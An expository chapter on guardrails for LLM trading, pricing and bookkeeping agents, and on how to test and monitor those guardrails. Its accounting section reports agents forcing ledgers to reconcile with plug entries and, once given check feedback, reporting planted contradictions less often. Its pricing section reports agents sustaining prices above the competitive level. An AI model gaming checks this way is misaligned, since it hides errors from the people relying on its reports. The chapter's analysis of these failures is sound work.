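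Agents took larger positions in volatile markets, when they should have taken smaller ones. Barton and colleagues report a median position of $3,500 in the calmest sixth of markets and $5,000 in the most volatile sixth. The median result per position worsened from −10.6 to −98.2 basis points. Liquidations explain only part of this drop, since the median still fell from −8.5 to −53.6 without them. When the researchers applied the same automatic exits to every position, entries in volatile markets did about as well as those in calm ones. The agents therefore chose trades no less well in volatile markets, but they took too much risk on each one.

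A better check limits the product of leverage and volatility. The standard deviation of hourly price changes was about 0.31% in the calmest markets and 1.75% in the wildest. At a leverage of 5, a typical hourly move therefore gains or loses 1.5% of the collateral in the first case and 8.8% in the second. If the rule is

leverage × hourly standard deviation ≤ 2.5%

then the highest permitted leverage is 8.1 in the calm markets and 1.4 in the wild ones.

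A position limit based on recent volatility is loosest just before a calm market becomes volatile, so it also needs an absolute maximum. It should apply only to new positions, because if agents had to reduce existing positions whenever volatility rose, they would all have to sell at the same time.

A developer can tighten a fixed bound by making it depend on the state, provided someone knows which part of the state matters. The relevant part is well known for leverage, but for a shop's prices it may be the weather or the date of a local festival, and nobody may have thought to put that in a rule.

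### Prices above the competitive level

Agents can also settle on prices that are within the limits but bad for customers. The pricing experiments of Bichler and colleagues allowed any price from the firm's cost of 0.10 to the customers' maximum of 0.36, although competition should have pushed prices close to cost.

The prices the agents set depended on how the researchers connected the model to the market. Some agents read the raw history of every round, including rivals' prices, and named one price per round. When they played one another, they could keep prices well above the competitive level. Other agents set their policy only once every 25 or 50 rounds, by reading a summary of past results and giving a probability for each possible price. These agents moved towards the competitive level.

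When the researchers mixed different kinds of agents, some markets fell into a cycle that they call *anchor-and-harvest*. One agent charged a very high price, and its rival learned to charge somewhat less and take the customers. From time to time, the first agent briefly cut its price to win them back, then raised it again. A limit on price changes would not necessarily prevent this cycle. The highest price on the grid at which neither of two firms gains by undercutting the other is 0.126. A cut from 0.36 to 0.126 is a factor of 2.9, so a threefold limit would allow it.

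Programs other than language models also do this. In the same market, two copies of a standard learning algorithm called UCB, which favours options that might be very profitable, kept prices at about 0.34. But 20 of 21 pairings of other standard algorithms ended near the competitive level after ten million rounds.

A seller is unlikely to discover the problem from its own records, since high prices and high profits look like success. Detecting it requires comparing the agents' prices with a competitive benchmark, which depends on costs and demand. The researchers knew both because they had designed the market. A regulator would have to estimate them, and a maximum price based on a poor estimate could force a firm to sell at a loss.

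Changing what the agent reads takes less work, and it lowered prices in these experiments. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the model and the prompt is not enough, because details such as how the history is presented and whether rivals' prices are visible also affect the outcome. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

### Many agents making the same choice

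The rush described earlier, in which 1,544 of 3,454 DX Terminal Pro vaults bought the same token within an hour, peaked at 441 purchases a minute. No check on single trades would have flagged these purchases. The agents' holdings also grew more alike over the whole event. For pairs of agents, Barton and colleagues divided the number of tokens both held by the number at least one held. The average rose from 0.304 to 0.473, which for two agents with six tokens each means going from just under three shared tokens to just under four.

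All these agents ran the same model on the same prompt template, so some agreement was inevitable. What the prompt displays can add to it. In the later DXAP system, agents could trade about 100 contracts, but their prompt highlighted only nine: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most traded. These nine received 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if agents had chosen at random. The third-biggest riser was 1.75 times as likely to attract a position as the fourth, which was similar but not on the list. This is strong evidence that the list influenced the agents' choices. Showing different agents different lists would be an easy way to spread out their choices, but the researchers do not report trying it.

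Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimated what such agreement can cost in a falling market. They first asked three models what each would do with 300 shares after various price changes. gpt-5.6-luna never traded on price changes alone. deepseek-v4-flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. gemini-3.5-flash sold less often in that situation and often bought after a fall if its position was new.

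The researchers then simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100. Up to 800 agents each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, choosing with the probabilities measured for one of the models. Other simulated traders, who knew the share's true value, bought whenever the price fell below $100, at 80 shares per second for each dollar below that.

Suppose an outside trader sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. Buyers take 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below the true value, so the price has to fall about $9.17 below that value before they buy as fast as the trader sells. In the simulation without agents, the price fell 9.2% and recovered within minutes. With 400 agents that behaved like deepseek-v4-flash, it fell 17.3%, because agents with losing positions sold as the price dropped. With 800, it fell 23.7%. Agents that behaved like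 gpt-5.6-luna did not make the fall any larger.

The investors behind the 400 agents ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares. Each sale was an understandable reaction to a loss, so this result could happen without any agent making an abnormal decision.

### Which controls helped

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work on prices and positions without calling the model. A *fast halt* freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by three times the standard deviation of one-minute changes in a calm market. A *loss limit* stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, and caps its holding at 300 shares. The third control copies the pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. The price may not move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes, and if it stays at that boundary for 15 seconds,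 trading stops for five minutes.

The table shows the average largest fall with agents that behaved like deepseek-v4-flash. In the moderate case, the outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

| Setting | Moderate outside selling | Heavy outside selling |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, exchange pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, loss limit | 3.3% | 9.2% |
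| 400 agents, fast halt | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast halt removed the agents' effect completely. The loss limit did so only in the heavier crash, perhaps because a smaller fall gives agents more time to sell before they have lost 3%. The exchange pause left almost half of the extra fall in the heavier crash and had no effect in the moderate one. Its boundary follows the five-minute average, which falls along with the price.

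Capping the size of orders helps too, but less. When each agent sold in two equal parts, the heavy crash reached 13.2%, and with four parts it reached 11.2%. Mixing all three models also helps, partly because a third of the agents never sold on price alone. With the mixture, the crash reached 12.8%. When agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash deepened to 35.9%.

The fast halt sometimes stops trading for no good reason. In a calm hour, it halted trading among 400 deepseek-v4-flash agents 0.6 times on average and among 400 gemini-3.5-flash agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades were enough to trigger it. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

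A halt could also trap investors in a share that has really lost value. A test of this risk lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than if they had held. With the fast halt and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

These results held across 15 variations of the market, but every variation assumes that some traders always know the true value and have the money to buy. Those traders bring the price back if the agents are frozen for ten minutes, but in a real panic they may be absent or equally frightened. The measurements of behaviour also rest on only nine answers per model in each situation, although resampling those answers moved the 17.3% figure only between 15.8% and 18.1%. Developers can halt only their own agents, so the price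 will still fall if other firms run the same model without a halt.

### When the rule causes the crash

The loss limit in that simulation stops an agent from trading but doesn't sell its shares. A *stop-loss* sells them after the same 3% loss, with much worse results. With a stop-loss, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, counting every type of shock in the study. It collapsed in all 150 runs with heavy outside selling, even with the fast halt switched on, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the halt.

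One agent's sale can set off a chain reaction. In calm conditions, selling 300 shares lowers the simulated price by 12 cents, which may push the next agent past a 3% loss, at which point its code sells as well. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 at that rate, and the actual drop would be larger because each sale has a larger effect when prices are already moving fast.

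This result can be consistent with the previous section's finding that closing positions at a 2% loss, together with a profit target, improved the average result. Barton and colleagues calculated that benefit one position at a time, assuming that the sale did not affect market prices. That assumption is reasonable for a small account in a large market, but it fails when many accounts use the same threshold and together own a large share of what they are selling. A developer cannot find this problem by testing one agent, however many times they repeat the test.

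Wang and Saxena recommend that a breached limit should halt the agent without selling its position. This works for ordinary shares, which an investor can hold for as long as necessary, but less well for leveraged positions, which an exchange will liquidate if losses continue, whatever the agent's code does. For leveraged positions, starting smaller is safer than any exit rule.

Stopping can also cause harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted all stock trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both levels on January 4, the rule's first day, and again on January 7, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator then suspended the rule.

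A common explanation is that investors who feared a halt hurried to sell before it, which brought the halt closer. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause could do so only until prices fell a little further. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the rule may have sped up the decline more than caused it.

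The simulated agents could not rush to sell before a halt, because their probabilities of selling depended on the price change and their own losses, and they had no information that a halt was near. Agents that read about a halt in their prompt might well do so. In earlier experiments, agents often treated a stated limit as a target, and a halt threshold could be even more dangerous if they treat it as a deadline. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the threshold out of the prompt and, if there are two thresholds, setting them far apart.

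### Accounts that balance and are still wrong

Accountants use a check called *reconciliation*, which compares two records that ought to agree, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement. Suppose the ledger shows $100,000 in cash and the bank statement shows $97,600. The right response is to find out where the $2,400 went. But an agent can instead record a "miscellaneous expense" of $2,400, which makes the two figures agree, so the check passes. If the real cause was a supplier who took the same payment twice, the company will never ask for its money back.

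In 2025, Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, ran AccountingBench, a test in which models closed the monthly books of a real software company for a year. The researchers compared the results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were usually within 1% after the first month. Later, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

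Models sometimes recorded a transaction before they understood it, and then struggled to correct it. They also forced accounts to reconcile. Such an entry does more harm in a long run than in a single task, because each month's books start from the previous month's balances.

Newer models do better work, but a passed check can still mislead them. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria that experts had written for 160 bookkeeping tasks. In one sample task, a different model, Muse Spark 1.1, reviewed costs that a law firm had paid on behalf of its clients. It compared the balance in the firm's list of these costs with the one in the general ledger. Both were $0.00, and its other comparisons also passed, so it concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment.

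The firm had recorded $23,500 of attorney fees as its own expenses. Those fees were missing from both records, so the records agreed. The model had found the relevant bills but never opened the document with instructions on how to treat them.

Checks on the form of an agent's actions did little to prevent errors like this one. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a stricter set-up that validated the values in each tool call, offered only the necessary tools and blocked repeated calls. Scores rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The researchers also classified 74 failures by the three best models in the standard set-up. Most were errors in reasoning, and none were errors in using a tool.

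Feedback from a check can even make an agent less likely to report a problem. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models invoices, bank statements and other documents, and asked for accounting entries and a balance sheet. Code added up the model's own entries. If the total differed from the balance sheet, the model received a message such as "submitted $48,500, replayed $51,300" and one chance to revise. This raised the share of fully correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three models.

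In some cases, however, the researchers had planted a contradiction in the documents, such as an invoice with a wrong total. The correct answer was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. With the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right contradiction 52 percentage points less often, and Qwen 3 235B 17 points less often. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell by 13 points, which could be chance. A message about a difference between two totals prompts the model to remove the difference, but gives it no information about whether the documents can be trusted.

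The check also didn't verify the evidence cited for each entry, because a wrong citation doesn't change the totals. In baseline tests of Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents.

One remedy is to let the agent report that the records do not agree and that it doesn't know why, and to give it a place to put the unexplained amount until a person looks at it. Otherwise the agent can finish only by eliminating the difference. Code can also check the documents for contradictions before sending feedback about totals. Neither change helps with the attorney fees, because there was no difference to report.

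A second agent could search for errors that the rules miss, but it may produce more work than it saves. Theodoro and Theodoro (*Priced, not passed*, 2026) created fictional tax records for Brazilian companies, inserted errors, and priced each missed error mostly by the fine it could bring. In their first test, a set of rules caught 28 of the 30 errors of the kinds it covered and, by design, none of the errors that needed judgement.

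In a later, exploratory test on 60 companies, adding an agent to a stronger set of rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 false ones. With each false finding counted as 250 reais of wasted work, the agent's average benefit was too small to distinguish from zero, and it raised the total cost for 45 of the 54 companies where it made a difference. Results were better when the same model only transcribed scanned pages and the rules checked the transcription. This setup cost less than the rules with the added agent for 54 companies and more for none.

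## Testing the guardrails and judging a run that used them

A developer can find many faults in a guardrail before launch. The first tests can replay saved situations and insert known errors, which takes few or no new calls to the model. The developer can then count false alarms by running the checks without enforcing them, and finally compare whole runs with and without enforcement.

### Replaying saved states

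When Barton and colleagues compared prompts for DX Terminal Pro on their 3,000 saved situations, they drew 60 samples for each level of each user setting. That is enough to show large differences in behaviour. But if an agent trades in 10% of 60 samples, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. And if none of the 60 samples contains an error, the true error rate could still be 5%, by the rule of three.

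Such an archive is more useful for testing guardrails, because the checks are ordinary code. If the archive also contains the action the agent chose in each situation, the developer can alter that action and run the checks on it without calling the model. Applying ten kinds of error to the action in each of 3,000 situations produces 30,000 tests, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. The archive should include awkward situations, such as a new product with no previous price.

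### Inserting known errors

To test a price check, the developer multiplies each saved price by 10, 100 and 1,000, and counts how many of the results the check accepts. The test should also include smaller errors, because almost any limit would catch a thousandfold one. For example, a price per kilogram entered where the system expects a price per pound is off by a factor of 2.2.

Repeated orders need a different test because each copy looks normal. An agent may send an order twice because the connection failed before the confirmation arrived. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, saved 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of the same software while causing crashes and repeated requests. Each of the simpler versions carried out the action more than once in 117 of 200 trials. The full version never did, partly because it gave every action an identifier that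 the receiving system could recognise, but it ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version.

When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system for an action's outcome, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the software crashed just after an action, it could no longer determine whether the action had taken place. An identifier also doesn't help if the agent loses track of an earlier order and reorders, because the new order gets a new identifier. Preventing that requires a check on the total quantity already on order.

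The developer can also put the error in the information the agent reads, which tests the agent and the checks together. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that does this by changing the responses agents get from their tools. Across five set-ups, agents passed an average of 4 to 5 out of 10 tests when the data was bad, but 9 or 10 when a tool failed outright. A wrong cost figure is therefore a more useful test than an error message.

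An inserted error sometimes never reaches the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached two kinds of fault to particular tools. The agent did not always call those tools, so the faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials, and the study excluded the rest. If a fault occurs in 71% of trials and the agent fails half of those, counting the other trials as successes would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 36%.

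The timing of other information matters too. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) inserted false information into customer-service tasks. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point, but in only 17 of those runs did it see the evidence before first using the false information. A pricing agent that reads the correct invoice after setting its price has not ignored the invoice, and putting the invoice in the prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

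### Running the checks without enforcing them

In *shadow mode*, the checks record what they would have rejected, but every action takes effect. A person then reads the record and marks the false alarms. When real money is at stake, the developer should keep the existing checks in force and use shadow mode only for a new rule.

Shadow mode can overcount or undercount false alarms. If an agent sets a price of 50,000 by mistake and corrects it to 50 the next month, a limit on price changes flags the correction as well as the error. With enforcement on, the limit would have blocked the error, leaving nothing to correct. Shadow mode can undercount when an agent wants to halve its price, because the cut goes through and is flagged only once. If the check blocked the cut, the agent might try again every month and set off a false alarm each time.

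### Comparing whole runs

Only a full run shows how agents react to being blocked. Nandi and colleagues generated the random events in their simulated stock market before trading began, so that sessions with and without order checks faced the same events. The model made new decisions in each session and could read the reason for any rejection. Xu's replays held the model's responses fixed, which isolated the effect of the software but could not show how the model would react to a block.

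Using the same random seeds removes only the differences that the seeds control. In Long and colleagues' Beer Game, customer demand was identical in every run, yet GPT-5 mini's costs had a coefficient of variation of 45%. With that much variation, the estimated effect of a guardrail has a margin of error of about 23% of the mean cost with 30 runs per setting, and about 100% with three.

Testing each rule alone is also useful because it can show which one causes a loss. Nandi and colleagues ran simple trading programs under two rules, a cap on the total quantity on offer and a limit on frequent cancellations. A large market maker's trading volume fell by 9% with both rules in place but rose slightly with the cap alone, so the cancellation limit caused the drop.

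A cap of twice the normal quantity in the market barely affected two programs that were each buying a fixed amount. With a cap equal to the normal quantity, they completed 20 and 8 percentage points less of their orders, and the large market makers could hardly trade at all.

### Choosing between two limits

Suppose a developer has to choose between two limits on monthly price changes. The tighter one allows rises of up to 49%, and the looser one allows a price to triple. The developer inserts each kind of error into 1,000 saved decisions. The expected results below assume the same fat-tailed price changes as before, with 6,336 pricing decisions per run:

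| Test | 49% limit | Threefold limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catches, price × 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Catches, price × 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Catches, price × 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Catches, kilograms for pounds | 999 | 3 |
| Catches, repeated order | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms per run | 15 | almost none |
| Cost of false alarms per run, at 20 each | 300 | almost none |

The choice between the two limits depends on the mix-up between kilograms and pounds, because both limits do equally well on errors of a factor of ten or more and neither catches a repeated order. Repeated orders need a separate check.

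If each missed mix-up costs 2,000, the tighter limit is worth the 300 per run that its false alarms cost only if mix-ups happen more than 0.15 times per run, or about once in 42,000 decisions. By the rule of three, it takes about 127,000 decisions, or 20 runs, without a mix-up to show that the rate is lower. A developer without that much data could start with the tighter limit and loosen it later, or remove the cause by having code convert all weights to one unit.

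### What to log in a live run

For every decision, the log should contain the proposed action, the action that took effect, any rule that fired, and the value before and after. If a firm proposes a price of 50,000 under a 27% limit, the entry might be:

`month=57 firm=12 old=50 proposed=50000 rule=max_change limit=63.56 attempt=2 executed=50`

The developer should log accepted actions as well as rejected ones, because calculating a rejection rate requires both. The log should also record the version of the rules, because a change in a limit can look like a change in the agents' behavior.

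DX Terminal Pro linked each action to the user's instructions, the full prompt, the model's reasoning, the result of the checks and the final outcome. According to Barton and colleagues, these links matter because summary statistics don't distinguish between the reasons an agent might fail to make a trade. The model may have been confused, the user's instructions may have contradicted each other, or a check may have correctly rejected the order.

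### Warning signs

Values that cluster just below a limit are one warning sign. With the 49% limit and the price changes assumed above, a run should contain about two rises between 46% and 49%. If it contains fifty, the agents may be treating the limit as a target, or the system may be clamping much larger proposals. A reviewer can tell which by checking the proposed values in the log.

A rising rejection rate suggests something has changed, such as the market, the model or a data source. Fifteen false alarms per run across all 44 prices is about one every ten months. Three in the same month would happen by chance in only about 3% of runs, so that is reason enough to check the log.

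A long period without alarms is also suspicious, because the check may have stopped working. At the same rate, the chance of no alarms in four simulated years is below 1%. The developer can test the check by regularly sending it an absurd price that the system will never execute.

Repeated retries by one agent usually mean the cause of its rejected decisions is still there. If one firm accounts for 12 of the 15 rejections and always proposes about 100 times its old price, it is probably confusing cents with dollars. An overall rejection rate would not show this, so the developer should also count rejections and retries for each agent.

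### A chart that detects drift

None of these signs reveals a price that rises by a moderate amount most months. A *cumulative-sum chart*, a method from factory quality control, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. For rising prices, the rule is

S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t − 1) + x(t) − k

Here x(t) is the logarithm of the ratio of this month's price to last month's, and k is an allowance for normal movement. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, years of falling prices would build up a large negative total that could hide a later rise.

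Suppose a price starts at 50, with k = 0.03 and h = 0.40:

| Month | Price | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.71 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 53.63 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 60.46 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 66.82 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 66.82 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 77.64 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 84.10 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 95.78 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The largest monthly rise is 16%, so a 27% limit would allow every monthly change. The chart raises an alarm in month 8, by which time the price has almost doubled.

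The chart also raises false alarms. If monthly changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 and there is no drift, these settings produce just under 20 false alarms per run across 44 prices. Raising h to 0.60 cuts this to about three, but real drift then takes longer to detect. An alarm should alert a person rather than block the price automatically, because it may be false or the firm's costs may have doubled too.

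The chart also misses drift that is slower than the allowance, k. When k is 0.03, a steady rise of 3% a month never accumulates, although it multiplies a price by about 70 over 144 months. A second chart for the average price of all 44 goods helps if they drift together. If the prices otherwise move independently, the standard deviation of their average is only about 0.012. This allows a much smaller k, so the chart can detect a general rise of 1% a month.

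### When a guardrail looks like a finding

In a research simulation, a guardrail can change the result being studied. Suppose a firm's costs double and its agent immediately tries to double the price. If code reduces any larger change to a 10% monthly limit, the price takes eight months to double. To a reader who sees only the price, this looks like *price stickiness*, the tendency of prices to adjust slowly, although the guardrail caused the delay.

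A limit stated in the prompt can have a similar effect without a single rejection, because the agents may simply stay below it.

According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a central design question in this kind of simulation is how much behaviour to leave to the models and how much to write as rules. A guardrail moves some behaviour from the models to the rules, and readers who don't know about it will attribute the rules' effects to the agents. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that a simulation can match real data overall without its individual agents behaving realistically, so realistic results don't show how much of the behaviour came from the agents.

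### What a paper should report

Current papers rarely give enough detail to check for this. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes a standard for describing such simulations. The standard covers how code reads the model's output, what makes an output invalid, how often the system retries, what happens when every attempt fails, and how often failures occur. In the paper's review of 28 published simulations, 93% did not report a failure rate, and 85% gave no usable description of how the system retries. One person did all the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but scoring errors could not explain such a large gap in reporting.

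Downes and colleagues also tested whether the fallback for unreadable answers matters, using a game in which 24 agents try to agree on one of two letters. Changing the fallback left the share of runs that settled on the letter M at 35%, probably because fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable. With 20 runs per setting, however, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

This result may not apply to prices. In the game, a fallback can at worst pick the wrong one of two letters, but a single blocked price could have been a thousand times too high. A rule that is rarely triggered can still matter, so a paper should report the size of the blocked proposals as well as their number.

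It should also report how the results change when the limits change, because even an apparently minor choice can have a large effect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a game where two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and presented the same personality description either as prose or as a bulleted list. Cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list for gpt-5.2, but the difference was only about 1 point for deepseek-v3.2. Each setting had 30 runs.

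Ye and colleagues distinguish choices that represent something in the world from choices that only concern the implementation. SimCity's interest-rate smoothing represents how real central banks behave, since they also adjust rates gradually. A safety limit on price changes usually has no real-world counterpart, so a finding that depends on it is about the software rather than the economy.

A paper on a simulated economy should state every rule with its numbers and fallback, and say which limits the agents could read about. It should also report how often each rule fired, and repeat the main results with the limits halved and doubled. Suppose the natural logarithm of a price can change by at most 0.24 a month, and the researchers want to know how quickly a price recovers after being cut in half. With limits of 0.12, 0.24 and 0.48, doubling the price takes at least six, three and two months.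 If recovery takes about that long in each case, the limit determines how fast the price recovers, but if it takes 14 months in all three, the cause is something else.

### SimCity's slow prices as an open question

Feng and colleagues deliberately introduced shocks, and they interpret the gradual recovery of prices afterwards as price stickiness. Readers can't tell whether the checks contributed to the slow recovery, because the paper includes neither the checks' rules nor a count of how often they fired.

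The evidence suggests that the checks were not the main cause. Checks aimed at changes of several orders of magnitude would not delay a price that only had to double. Prices also settled within a few steps from various starting points, which would be unlikely under a tight limit. The agents may have chosen to change prices slowly, or the 12-month averages in their prompts may have led them to.

Researchers could largely determine where the price stickiness came from by logging proposed prices. If the firms proposed small changes, the stickiness came from the agents or their prompts. If they proposed large changes that the checks reduced or blocked, it came at least partly from the checks.

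New runs could answer the remaining questions at modest cost. The researchers could repeat the price cut with the original limits, halved limits, doubled limits, and no checks, using three seeds for each. Feng and colleagues estimate that a standard run costs about $180, although their figure of $0.25 per step implies only $45. The 12 runs would cost between $540 and $2,160. The three runs without checks would also give a first count of how often SimCity's agents set an absurd price.
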